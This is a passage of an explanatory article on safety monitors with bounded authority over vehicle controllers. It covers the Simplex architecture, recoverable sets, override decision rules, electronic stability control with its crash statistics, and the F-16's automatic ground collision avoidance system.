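# Safety monitors that intervene before control is lost: bounded authority over AI controllers in cars and aircraft

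## What it means to intervene before control is lost, with limited authority

A safety monitor watches the person or software controlling a vehicle, and corrects the control inputs or takes over while the vehicle can still recover. Many cars and airliners already have one. Electronic stability control brakes single wheels when a car begins to slide, and the envelope protection in some airliners keeps the crew from flying too slowly or banking too steeply. Engineers now want similar protection for controllers that learned their behaviour from data, such as neural networks, because they can rarely prove in advance what these controllers will do.

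*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the general method. The paper notes that safety evidence in commercial aviation has to cover any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and that neural networks are often too complex for a proof of that kind. Run-time assurance leaves the complicated controller as it is and surrounds it with a smaller mechanism that engineers can check. The primary controller is the human or software that normally commands the vehicle, and is called the AI controller when it is software that learned its behaviour. The monitor watches the vehicle's state and the primary controller's commands. When the monitor triggers, a backup controller takes over, often a single fixed manoeuvre such as hard braking. Each component's authority is how far, how fast, for how long and how often it may move the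 controls.

### Skids, stalls and the recoverable set

When a car enters a wet bend too fast, its rear tyres can start to slide and the tail swings outward. A tyre with grip would push the tail back into line, but a sliding tyre cannot produce any more side force, so the swing grows and the car spins. Motion is called unstable when a small disturbance grows in this way instead of dying out. Braking the outer front wheel produces a turning force against the spin. According to *Success Stories* (2019), a collection from the Control Systems Society of the engineering body IEEE, the electronics estimate the slide and command the brakes within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and no driver could brake four wheels separately while also cutting engine torque.

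An aircraft wing produces more lift as it tilts up against the oncoming air, until it reaches a critical angle. Beyond that angle the wing stalls, which means the airflow breaks away from its upper surface and lift drops. Pulling back on the stick normally raises the aircraft, but a pilot who does so to stop the descent in a stall tilts the wing further and makes the aircraft sink faster. Di Donato, Balachandran and colleagues define loss of control as leaving the admissible flight envelope. Engineers use the more general term "operating envelope" for the range of speeds, attitudes, loads and conditions in which a vehicle remains safely controllable.

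To prevent a crash, a safety monitor has to act before control is lost, which happens some time before the impact. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the requirement "do not hit the wall", but no brakes can save it, so a monitor that waited for the requirement to be broken would act too late. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed v at distance d from the wall can stop only if v² ≤ 2ad, where a is the maximum deceleration its brakes can provide.

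The states that satisfy this inequality form the car's recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup controller, with its limited authority, can still keep the vehicle safe. Let φ(t; x) be the state the vehicle reaches t seconds after the backup controller takes over in state x. Then x is in the recoverable set if φ(t; x) satisfies every safety requirement for all t ≥ 0. The set depends on both the vehicle and its backup controller, so weaker brakes or a less effective escape manoeuvre make it smaller. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno use a similar notion, "enforceable states", in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, and their definition accounts for the vehicle's inertia. From each enforceable state, some command must exist that leaves the vehicle in another enforceable state when the next control period begins. The monitor has to act at the edge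 of this set, because one period later the backup controller may no longer be able to keep the vehicle safe.

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, treat finding this region as a key step in deciding when to switch. Designers can compute it in advance, so the check is quick in flight or on the road, but the calculation becomes intractable for complicated vehicles and tends to return a region much smaller than the true one. The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre from each new state. The simulation cannot run forever, so it has to end in a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the longer the simulated manoeuvre, the more sensor noise and model errors can degrade the prediction.

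### The Simplex arrangement

The standard way to put these parts together came out of Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and was first meant for upgrading industrial software. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted operators to be able to change a running system even if the new module contained errors. In *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) examined the control problems that such a switch raises and demonstrated the design on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, which coats surfaces with thin films. Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis committee Sha chaired, describes the principle as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

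A Simplex system has a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor and a switch, and it runs through a short cycle many times a second. The primary controller proposes a command, and the monitor predicts what state the vehicle would be in at the end of the cycle if it followed that command. The switch passes the command through if the predicted state is in the recoverable set, and otherwise sends the backup controller's command instead. Phan et al. (2019), who apply this arrangement to neural networks, call a proposed command "unrecoverable" if it would take the vehicle outside that set.

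Suppose the vehicle starts inside the recoverable set. The check passes only commands that keep the vehicle inside the set, and the backup controller's commands also keep it there, by the definition of the set. The vehicle therefore never leaves the set, whatever the primary controller proposes. This safety argument does not depend on how the primary controller works, so a method for upgrading factory software also suits neural networks, and engineers need not repeat the proof each time they retrain the network.

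The argument still depends on the vehicle model and on the monitor itself. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from the model no longer hold when the real vehicle deviates significantly from it. The monitor must also keep working when the software it supervises fails. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) puts the learning-based components and the safety-critical functions on one chip but in two strongly isolated domains, so that a fault or intrusion on the AI side does not reach the backup controller.

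A monitor can also fail by responding too late. De Niza and colleagues kept a small drone inside a virtual fence with a monitor that used a general-purpose logic solver to check each command. A person with a game controller stood in for the unpredictable AI. The solver was sometimes too slow, and the team never obtained a guaranteed upper limit on its running time. When it was too slow, a simpler, verified routine kept the drone inside the fence by commanding a hover just before the deadline.

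*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that engineers verify the backup controller before use. Hobbs and colleagues explain how such a scheme can still be safe. The backup controller only proposes escape plans, and the monitor checks each one. If a new plan fails the check, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed. An ASTM standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft also builds on Simplex, and calls the backup controller the recovery function.

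### Switching, latched switching and filtering

Designers must decide when the primary controller regains control after the monitor has triggered. With plain switching, it does so as soon as the danger condition clears. This keeps interventions short, but near the edge of the recoverable set it can produce chatter, in which command alternates rapidly between the controllers as the primary pushes the vehicle towards the edge and the backup pushes it away. Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators, interrupted equipment and uncomfortable passengers among the results.

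A latched switch stays with the backup controller until a separate release condition is met. The condition may be the end of a fixed period, a particular attitude or speed, or a human decision to take back control. The automatic ground-collision system on the F-16 fighter continues its recovery until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Latching prevents rapid switching between controllers and gives the manoeuvre time to work, but it also prolongs any mistaken intervention.

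A safety filter can adjust the primary controller's command instead of switching to another controller. At each moment, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest command that keeps the vehicle in the recoverable set. It minimises |u − u_des|² over the permitted commands u, where u_des is the primary controller's command. Far from danger, u_des is itself permitted, so the filter changes nothing. Near the edge of the recoverable set, the filter changes the command slightly, then more as the vehicle gets closer. The constraints usually come from barrier functions, which limit how quickly the vehicle may approach the edge. Filters act more smoothly than switches but need more computing and a model whose rates of change the computer can calculate.

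*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a design between a switch and a filter, in which an enforcer edits individual commands. In the worked example, a car starts 95 metres behind another and must stay more than 10 metres back, but a faulty cruise controller keeps commanding it to accelerate. The enforcer delays the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, inserts a command at 5.22 seconds to hold speed, suppresses another acceleration at 9 seconds and inserts a deceleration at about 10.67 seconds. Without the enforcer, the car breaks the 10-metre limit. The example also shows how cautious such a rule can be. When the enforcer blocks the acceleration at 9 seconds, the gap is still 79 metres. The positions given imply a closing speed of about 5.5 m/s, which braking at the permitted 3 m/s² would eliminate within about 5 metres.

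### Limits on the controller and limits on the monitor

"Bounded authority" can refer to the primary controller or to the monitor. Simplex bounds the primary controller's authority by passing all its commands in the middle of the recoverable set, but only those that lead back inside at the edge. This lets engineers put an unverified AI controller in a vehicle.

The monitor's authority needs limits because it acts on sensor readings and a model, either of which may be wrong. Designers can limit how far it may move the controls, how quickly that command may build up, how long each intervention may last, and how often it may intervene again. Limiting the size of a command reduces the damage a single bad reading can do, while limiting its duration helps if the bad reading persists. Limiting repetition guards against a series of interventions that are each survivable but together are not.

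Three sorts of error need separate names, since a limit that reduces one can increase another:

- A false intervention happens when no hazard exists, usually because of wrong sensor data or a wrong model.
- A nuisance intervention responds to a real hazard, but earlier than a competent operator needed it.
- A missed intervention comes too late or not at all.

How many unnecessary and missed interventions a designer should accept depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors. A door that reopens unnecessarily delays passengers only briefly, so designers can tolerate many false interventions to keep the door from closing on someone. In a fighter, an unnecessary pull-up can ruin the mission. To compare designs, Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the backup controller is in control, how much it changes the desired input, whether it avoids intervening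 when the system is far from its safety limits, and how much freedom it leaves the primary controller.

### Less authority means acting earlier

The recoverable set depends on what the backup controller may do, so every limit on the monitor makes the set smaller. A braking calculation shows by how much. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and 0.3 seconds pass between detection and braking. The distance it needs is

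stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

where t is the delay and a the deceleration. The delay uses up 6 metres. Braking at 8 m/s², roughly the limit of good tyres on a dry road, takes another 25 metres, for a total of 31. If the designers allow the monitor only half that braking, the second part doubles to 50 metres and the total becomes 56.

| Braking the monitor may use | Distance at which it must act | Time before impact at constant speed |
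|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 31 m | 1.6 s |
| 6 m/s² | 39 m | 2.0 s |
| 4 m/s² | 56 m | 2.8 s |
| 2 m/s² | 106 m | 5.3 s |

Limiting how hard a monitor can brake makes each false intervention milder, but it also makes needless interventions more frequent because the monitor has to brake earlier. Suppose an attentive driver has seen the obstacle and plans to brake at 45 metres, which leaves ample room. The monitor with full braking never triggers, but the gentler one brakes 11 metres before the driver would have, which is a nuisance intervention. At longer range, the obstacle also has more time to drive off and the driver has more time to steer round it, so more of the hazards the monitor predicts would have come to nothing.

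Overestimating the available braking has a worse result. Suppose the monitor assumes 8 m/s² and waits until the obstacle is 31 metres away, but the wet road allows only 4 m/s². The car travels 6 metres before the brakes take effect and reaches the obstacle 25 metres later at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). A careful designer who cannot measure the road surface has to plan for a wet one, so uncertainty about the surface, like a loss of authority, means the monitor must intervene earlier.

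A limit on how long a monitor can intervene may make a full recovery impossible. If the monitor can apply full braking for at most one second, it can slow the car from 20 to 12 m/s but can't stop it, however early it starts braking. Such a monitor can reduce the severity of a crash or give the driver more time, but its designers have to rely on someone else to complete the recovery.

### When to override

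The monitor can wait no later than the edge of the recoverable set to act. Acting earlier is sometimes better, because the model is uncertain or because a gentler recovery does less harm. A general rule is to intervene when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the loss from overriding. In the simplest form of this rule, if waiting carries a probability p of a loss L, and overriding causes a loss C, the monitor should act when p × L > C.

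That comparison leaves out that a monitor that waits now may still be able to act later. *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (Winder and Kuchar, 2004) includes these later opportunities in the design of warning systems. When the vehicle is well inside the recoverable set, waiting a second does little harm and may show that the hazard was never real. At the edge of the set, the monitor has no later chance to act, so the comparison has to include the full loss from not intervening.

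Balachandran and Atkins (2016), in *An Autonomous Override System to Prevent Airborne Loss of Control*, apply the same mathematics to the act of taking control from a pilot. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each choice. Their state covers the aircraft's motion and controls, its health, the condition of the crew and the weather. The system has two actions: do nothing, or toggle control between the pilot and an "envelope-aware" backup controller. It picks the action with the highest value, where

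value = reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

and γ, set to 0.7 in their study, makes later consequences count for less.

All the rewards are penalties. The penalty is 1,000 for leaving the permitted range of airspeed, bank angle or altitude, and 10 for overriding a healthy crew. Two smaller penalties are 5 divided by the time since the last switch, which discourages rapid toggling, and 0.8 for every override so far. These weights affect how likely a violation must be before the monitor should override. A simple estimate ignores the two smaller penalties, treats the choice as override now or never, and assumes that the override is certain to prevent a violation lasting one step. With one-second steps, overriding then gives the lower expected penalty if the probability of a violation one second ahead exceeds about 1.4 per cent. The threshold is 6 per cent for a violation five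 seconds ahead and 35 per cent for one ten seconds ahead.

Balachandran and Atkins tested the system in simulation on a model of the Twin Otter, a small twin-engined transport. In one run, the aircraft may not descend below 2,400 metres and the pilot pushes the nose down. The monitor stays passive until the aircraft is near the limit, then overrides the pilot, climbs to 2,500 metres and hands control back. In another run, it takes over as the airspeed falls towards the stall and restores the speed. If the pilot keeps pushing the nose down after each recovery, the system eventually takes control and does not return it. The penalty on repeated handovers extends the monitor's control in this case, because when a pilot keeps making the same mistake, the easiest way to reduce handovers is to leave the computer in command.

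Computing time limits how far ahead the system can look. It builds a tree of sampled futures and picks the best first move. On an eight-core desktop computer, looking 5 seconds ahead took 0.04 to 0.42 seconds, depending on the number of samples. Looking 10 seconds ahead took between 0.6 and nearly 22 seconds, and looking 15 seconds ahead took more than 25. Five seconds may be enough warning for a stall, but a slow descent towards a mountain needs more. With longer time steps deeper in the tree and a coarser simulation of the aircraft, looking 55 seconds ahead took only 1.3 seconds at the smallest sample size.

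The rule is harder to apply during takeoff. If an engine fails, the aircraft can stop if it is early in the takeoff run, or fly if it is late enough. Between the two, there may be combinations of speed and runway position from which it can do neither, and a monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches one. In *Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management* (2017), Balachandran and Atkins modeled takeoff with 76,800 states and computed the best action for each in advance, so the monitor only has to look it up.

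The case study is an Emirates Airbus A340 that left Melbourne on 20 March 2009. The crew had entered a weight of 262.9 tons for an aircraft that weighed 362.9, so they took off with too little thrust. The aircraft ran past the end of the runway, struck its tail, and later returned for an emergency landing. In the simulation, the monitor can act without anyone noticing the typing error. It detects that the aircraft is too slow for the distance it has covered, overrides the crew, cuts the thrust and stops the aircraft well before the runway ends.

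In the same study, the monitor's behaviour depended heavily on the weights, which Balachandran and Atkins tuned by hand to favour the pilot. With a large penalty on time under computer control, the monitor corrected an excessive nose-up rotation but gave control back immediately, while the tail was still at risk of striking the runway. They then replaced the penalty for a tail strike with a fixed limit of zero on its probability, and the computer kept control until the model showed no remaining chance of a strike. Atkins and other colleagues later applied the approach to drones with failing motors or batteries in *Investigation of risk-aware MDP and POMDP contingency management autonomy for UAS* (Sharma, Kraske and colleagues, 2023).

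These results show that the rule can produce sensible overrides when its model is right. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would override a crew wrongly. The evidence comes from simulations, and Balachandran and Atkins acknowledge that they built those for the takeoff study so that unsafe states were more likely under the pilot than under the backup controller. In a real aircraft, an instrument fault could make unsafe states more likely under the backup controller. The published takeoff model assumes that every sensor works, and they suggest adding the health of the sensors to the state so that a suspect reading counts against handing control to the computer.

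## Electronic stability control in cars

Electronic stability control is a safety monitor with years of crash records from ordinary drivers, which the simulated overrides lack. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) phased it in as a requirement for new cars and light trucks between 2008 and 2011. The rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), explains how the system works and why the agency limited the requirement as it did.

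### Comparing the steering with the car's rotation

The system compares how fast the car should be turning with how fast it is turning. This rate of turning, called the yaw rate, is the speed at which the car rotates about a vertical axis. A car that drives halfway round a circle in 10 seconds turns through 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees per second.

From the steering angle and the speed, the computer works out the yaw rate the driver is asking for. The textbook formula for ordinary driving is

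intended yaw rate = v·δ / (L + K·v²)

where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels in radians, and L the distance between the axles. K describes how much more steering the car needs as it corners harder, and NHTSA notes that the computer treats it as constant. Take a car with L = 2.7 metres and K = 0.004, travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with its front wheels turned 2 degrees. The formula gives about 9.6 degrees per second. If the yaw sensor reads 15, the tail is swinging out, which engineers call oversteer. If it reads 5, the front tyres are sliding and the car is running wide, which is understeer.

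On a slippery road, a car can also slide sideways without much change in its yaw rate. A second sensor therefore measures sideways acceleration. In a steady turn, the yaw rate equals the sideways acceleration divided by the speed. If the measured yaw rate is higher than that, the nose is turning faster than the car's path is curving. The sideslip angle, which is the angle between where the car points and where it is moving, is then growing. The US standard requires every system to estimate either this angle or its rate of change.

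The standard does not specify how large the mismatch between the intended and measured yaw rates must be before the system starts to brake, so each maker sets its own threshold. NHTSA describes where the system should never act. On dry pavement, up to a sideways acceleration of about half that of gravity, an ordinary car's heading changes in proportion to the steering. The formula holds there, so the two rates agree. Beyond that point the car responds differently and often later, and few drivers have practice handling it.

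Electronic stability control treats the steering input as correct. When the car doesn't go where the driver steers, the system corrects its path, even if the driver is steering towards a tree. It would do the same if software were steering.

### Braking one wheel

In a left-hand bend, the system corrects oversteer by braking the right front wheel. This pulls the nose to the right, away from the bend, and uses up some of the tyre's grip, which reduces the sideways force pulling the nose into the bend. The system corrects understeer by braking the left rear wheel. This pulls the nose to the left and reduces the sideways force holding the tail in line. According to NHTSA, this double effect is why braking still works near the limit of grip, where extra steering achieves little even for expert drivers.

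The computer also cuts engine power, and it can brake the other wheels to slow the car as long as it keeps the braking uneven. A double lane change may need corrections for both oversteer and understeer within a few seconds. The driver keeps steering throughout, and usually only has to steer in the intended direction. Without the system, a driver whose car starts to spin has to steer briefly against the turn, which average drivers are unlikely to do in a panic.

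### Grip and the limits on authority

Stability control cannot add grip. The tightest bend a car can follow at speed v has a radius of v²/(μg), where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is the acceleration of gravity. At 25 m/s, that is about 71 metres on a dry road with μ = 0.9 and 127 metres on a wet one with μ = 0.5. A car that enters a tighter bend and cannot slow down in time will leave the road whichever wheel the computer brakes, although it should drift off instead of spinning. The system also can't help a driver who falls asleep and lets the car wander off the road, and it does not detect obstacles ahead, as automatic emergency braking does.

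Electronic stability control can act on the brakes and the engine, but the standard does not require it to control the steering. It need not work in reverse or below 20 km/h. Manufacturers may fit an off switch, because a driver stuck in sand or using snow chains may need the wheels to spin. The system must turn back on the next time the driver starts the car, except in some four-wheel-drive modes.

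NHTSA decided against requiring a related device, roll stability control, partly because it can work against the driver's steering. The device brakes the outer front wheel when the body leans far enough to suggest that the vehicle will tip over. This straightens the vehicle's path, so for a short distance it turns away from where the driver is steering. The agency wanted strong evidence before requiring manufacturers to install a device that does this, and in 2007 there was too little crash data. Members of the public had made a similar complaint about stability control itself. The agency replied that stability control helps the vehicle go where the driver steers, but conceded that it overrides the accelerator.

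Makers often limit the system further in sport utility vehicles (SUVs), programming it not to correct understeer on dry roads because turning a tall vehicle more sharply could tip it over. A driver whose SUV runs wide on a dry bend may therefore get no help in turning. Makers accept this because the correction could be more dangerous than the slide.

### The US test

NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014), usually called FMVSS 126, lists required equipment and sets a driving test on dry pavement. A machine turns the steering wheel so that every vehicle is tested the same way. It first finds the steering-wheel angle, A, that produces a sideways acceleration of 0.3 g at 80 km/h. For each swerve, it then turns the wheel to a multiple of A, which allows for the slower steering of large vehicles.

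The main test is the sine with dwell. The car coasts at 80 km/h while the machine turns the steering wheel one way and then the other, following a sine wave of 0.7 cycles per second. It holds the wheel at the second peak for half a second, then returns it to straight ahead. The movement takes just under two seconds. The first run uses an angle of 1.5A and each later run adds 0.5A, up to 6.5A or 270 degrees, whichever is greater, with a ceiling of 300 degrees. One series of runs starts to the left and another to the right. According to NHTSA, most vehicles without stability control spin during this manoeuvre.

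A car that keeps rotating after the steering wheel is straight is out of control, so the standard limits the yaw rate that remains. One second after the steering ends, the yaw rate must be no more than 35 per cent of the peak that followed the steering reversal, and at 1.75 seconds it must be no more than 20 per cent. If the peak was 40 degrees per second, the limits are 14 and 8 degrees per second.

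A car that hardly responds to its steering could meet both limits. Consumers Union, a consumer group, warned that makers might do this with poor tyres or slower steering. The standard therefore also requires the car to move sideways. In every run at 5A or more, its centre of gravity must be at least 1.83 metres from its original line 1.07 seconds after the steering begins, or 1.52 metres for vehicles with a rated weight above 3,500 kg. At 0.7 cycles per second, the steering wheel reaches its second peak at almost exactly that moment, so the test measures how far the car has moved sideways by the time the wheel is fully turned the other way.

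This requirement tests whether the monitor impedes the driver, and a similar rule applies to the ground-collision system in fighter aircraft. A monitor that braked hard at the first sharp turn of the wheel might prevent every spin, but the car would hit whatever the driver was trying to avoid.

The limit is not very demanding, because NHTSA based it on vehicles already on sale. All 62 vehicles that the agency and the carmakers' association tested met the original limit. The carmakers still argued that a cold day or a different track could push long pickup trucks and stretched limousines below it, and the agency relaxed it for heavy vehicles. The test measures the whole car, so an agile car could pass even if its monitor intervened more than necessary. It also does not count nuisance interventions in everyday driving.

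FMVSS 126 has no driving test for understeer. NHTSA looked for one but found that it would need a slippery surface, since many SUVs do not correct understeer on a dry one. Neither wet surface it considered was suitable. Wet asphalt varies from run to run, and wet basalt tile is almost as slick as ice, so manufacturers who tuned their systems for it might make oversteer control worse on ordinary wet roads. The agency instead requires the necessary equipment and lets its inspectors ask for documents explaining how the software limits understeer. Safety groups and BorgWarner, a parts supplier, objected to a requirement without a test.

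The check for faults is narrow too. A tester disconnects a component's power or wiring, drives the car, and sees whether a warning light comes on within two minutes. This tests whether the system detects a missing signal, not how it responds when a sensor sends a plausible but wrong value, which could make the system brake a wheel for no reason. The sine-with-dwell test is still in use, including in Transport Canada's *Electronic Stability Control Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025).

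### Crashes with and without stability control

The University of Iowa tested 120 drivers in a large driving simulator, half of them with stability control switched on. According to NHTSA, they faced three emergencies: a vehicle backing into their lane followed by an oncoming one, a bend that tightened without warning, and a sudden side wind. Drivers lost control in 50 of 179 runs without the system and in 6 of 179 with it, a reduction of 88 per cent. The difference can't be due to newer cars, because only the stability control setting changed. But every run contained an emergency, so we can't infer from the result how many crashes the system prevents on real roads.

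Crash records can, if researchers separate the system's effect from that of the cars and their owners. Early stability control came mostly in luxury cars, and people who buy those may drive differently from everyone else. For its first study, in 2004, NHTSA therefore compared models that had the system with earlier versions of the same models. It also needed to allow for how much each group was on the road, and used crashes between vehicles as a control group on the assumption that stability control does not affect them. Cars with the system had 699 single-vehicle crashes and 14,090 multi-vehicle ones. Cars without it had 1,483 and 19,444. The estimated reduction in single-vehicle crashes is

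1 − (699/1,483) / (14,090/19,444) = 35 per cent

The figure for SUVs was 67 per cent. In the same year, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported 56 per cent fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes.

If stability control also prevents some collisions between vehicles, the control group shrinks and the calculation understates the benefit. A follow-up study, which NHTSA relied on in draft form for the 2007 rule, used as its control group crashes in which the system could have made little difference, such as those where another vehicle struck a parked car. The 2006 draft estimated that stability control reduced single-vehicle crashes by 34 per cent for cars and 59 per cent for SUVs, and single-vehicle rollovers by 71 per cent for cars and 84 per cent for SUVs.

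Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, applied the method to fatal crashes up to 2011, with 59 car models and 54 light truck models, including SUVs and vans. He used at most the last three model years without the system and the first three with it, to keep the vehicles as similar as possible. For rollovers, he also excluded models and years in which new rollover curtain airbags could have distorted the comparison.

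| Type of fatal crash | Reduction in cars (95% confidence range) | Reduction in light trucks (95% confidence range) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle rolls over as the first event | 59.5% (48.7–68.1) | 74.0% (67.7–79.1) |
| Other single-vehicle crash, excluding pedestrians and cyclists | 31.3% (22.1–39.4) | 45.5% (39.2–51.1) |
| Multi-vehicle crash with the driver at fault | 16.1% (4.3–26.1) | 16.1% (7.8–23.7) |
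| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The result for pedestrians helps check whether stability control caused the other reductions. In most pedestrian crashes the driver has not lost control, so stability control should make little difference. If the other reductions came from more careful owners, pedestrian deaths would probably have fallen too.

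The size of the benefit is less certain than its existence. With the 2014 results, NHTSA lowered its estimate for cars from 55 to 37.8 per cent and raised its estimate for light trucks from 50 to 55.9 per cent. Kahane called one of the earlier car figures implausibly high and attributed it to a shortage of data. The studies also measure only the net effect. Any crash caused by a false intervention counts against the system, so the harm from such crashes must be much smaller than the benefit, but the totals don't show how often they happen.

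The most recent evaluation, *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025), extends the evidence to crashes of all severities. It used police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015 and adjusted for vehicle type and travel speed. Among vehicles that crashed, those with stability control were 47.7 per cent less likely to have rolled over as the first event in a single-vehicle crash, with a confidence interval of 16.1 to 67.3 per cent. The final model omits the driver's age and sex because neither made a significant difference. The interval is wide, and Webb excluded about half the vehicles because the police had not recorded their speed. The vehicles without stability control were also generally older when they crashed, so worn tyres or suspension may account for part of the difference.

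## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes full control of a fighter from its pilot for a few seconds, whereas stability control leaves the driver steering throughout. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014 and to F-35s in 2019. The primary controller is the human pilot, and the backup controller is an autopilot that flies one fixed manoeuvre. The system contains no machine learning (*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, 2023).

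Automatic ground collision avoidance is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, often because the pilot has passed out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the US Air Force had 34 such accidents with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, and 24 people died. Engineers had tried six warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and the systems often warned conscious pilots so early that the pilots ignored the warnings or switched the systems off.

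### From terrain map to pull-up

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of ground elevations. In flight, satellite positioning and inertial navigation, which tracks movement with onboard motion sensors, locate the aircraft on that map. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (2009), by Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, describes the calculation that the computer repeats throughout the flight.

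The computer collects the elevation points in an area around the aircraft's path, groups them into distance bands, and keeps the highest point in each. This reduces the landscape to a two-dimensional profile. The simplification is cautious because the computer treats a peak slightly to one side as if it were directly ahead.

At the same time, the computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. In this prediction, the aircraft continues as before for a short delay, then rolls, pulls up and climbs straight. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust. The pilot keeps control as long as the path stays above the terrain profile and its safety buffer. Otherwise, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, at which the pilot feels five times normal weight. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft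 will clear the terrain.

Two chevrons on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, give notice by moving towards each other as the aircraft approaches the trigger point, and there is also an audible warning. The pilot can stop the manoeuvre at any time or pull harder than the autopilot does. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot alone would have.

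Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

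### Measuring the margin in seconds

Earlier warning systems relied on height, but the height an aircraft needs to recover depends on its speed and dive angle. Suppose the aircraft is already upright and flies at a constant speed v over flat ground. If it pulls up at n g from a dive of angle γ, then

height lost = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration of gravity. Auto GCAS instead measures how many seconds remain before a recovery would only just clear the ground. Skoog calls this the available reaction time. For an aircraft that continues straight down its dive path, it is

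available reaction time = (height − height lost) / rate of descent

At zero, the aircraft is at the edge of the recoverable set. The table gives values for an aircraft flying at 200 m/s (about 390 knots) and pulling up at 5 g.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height with 0.5 s available | Height with 1.5 s available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 15 m | 33 m | 68 m |
| 30° | 134 m | 184 m | 284 m |
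| 60° | 480 m | 567 m | 740 m |

A monitor that always triggered at 567 metres would interrupt the pilot half a second before the last possible moment in the steepest of these dives and about 16 seconds before it in the shallowest. The F-22 fighter's programme office accepted some of this imprecision. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it kept the automatic recovery but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude.

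Pulling 5 g instead of 7 g means the monitor must act about 0.9 seconds earlier, because the pull-up from the 60-degree dive takes 480 metres rather than 326. The gentler pull is easier on the pilot's body, and Skoog lists staying within the pilot's physical limits among the things the flight tests had to check.

Engineers chose a single manoeuvre for the F-16 because they could verify it in advance and pilots would recognise it. The monitor therefore cannot switch to a turn, which might save an aircraft that can no longer climb over a ridge. Hobbs and colleagues report that designs for small drones and cargo aircraft consider three or more manoeuvres. With several available, the monitor can wait to intervene until the last one is about to stop working.

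### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, gives them as follows:

- **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
- **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation. Some documents call this requirement "do not impede".
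- **Prevent collisions.** It must manoeuvre the aircraft automatically to keep it from hitting the ground.

When two requirements conflict, the higher-priority one takes precedence. For example, if the inertial navigation fails during a dive, the system must stay passive, even though a recovery might still save the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues explain that with wrong data about which way is up, the autopilot could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Separate integrity checks therefore look for failed components. The system also must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or if the aircraft is too slow or its wing is close to a stall.

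The second requirement makes the monitor wait even when its sensors are working. Fighter pilots dive towards the ground on purpose, and in nearly all of these dives the pilot is awake and about to pull up. In a steep attack on a ground target, pulling up two seconds early would leave more room for error but spoil the attack. A monitor that intervened in every dive would interrupt many well-flown attacks for each pilot it rescued.

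Those interruptions could also lead to deaths, because the pilot can switch Auto GCAS off. Suppose an earlier trigger raised the share of collisions the system could prevent from 90 to 98 per cent. If the extra interruptions led pilots to switch it off for more than about 8 per cent of their dangerous flying, it would prevent fewer collisions than before. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) likewise ranks avoiding nuisances above recovering the aircraft.

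Pilots can also reduce the system's protection to fly more freely, without switching it off. Its normal mode keeps safety buffers that suit most flying, and its minimum mode shrinks them for very low flight.

### Finding the moment pilots would accept

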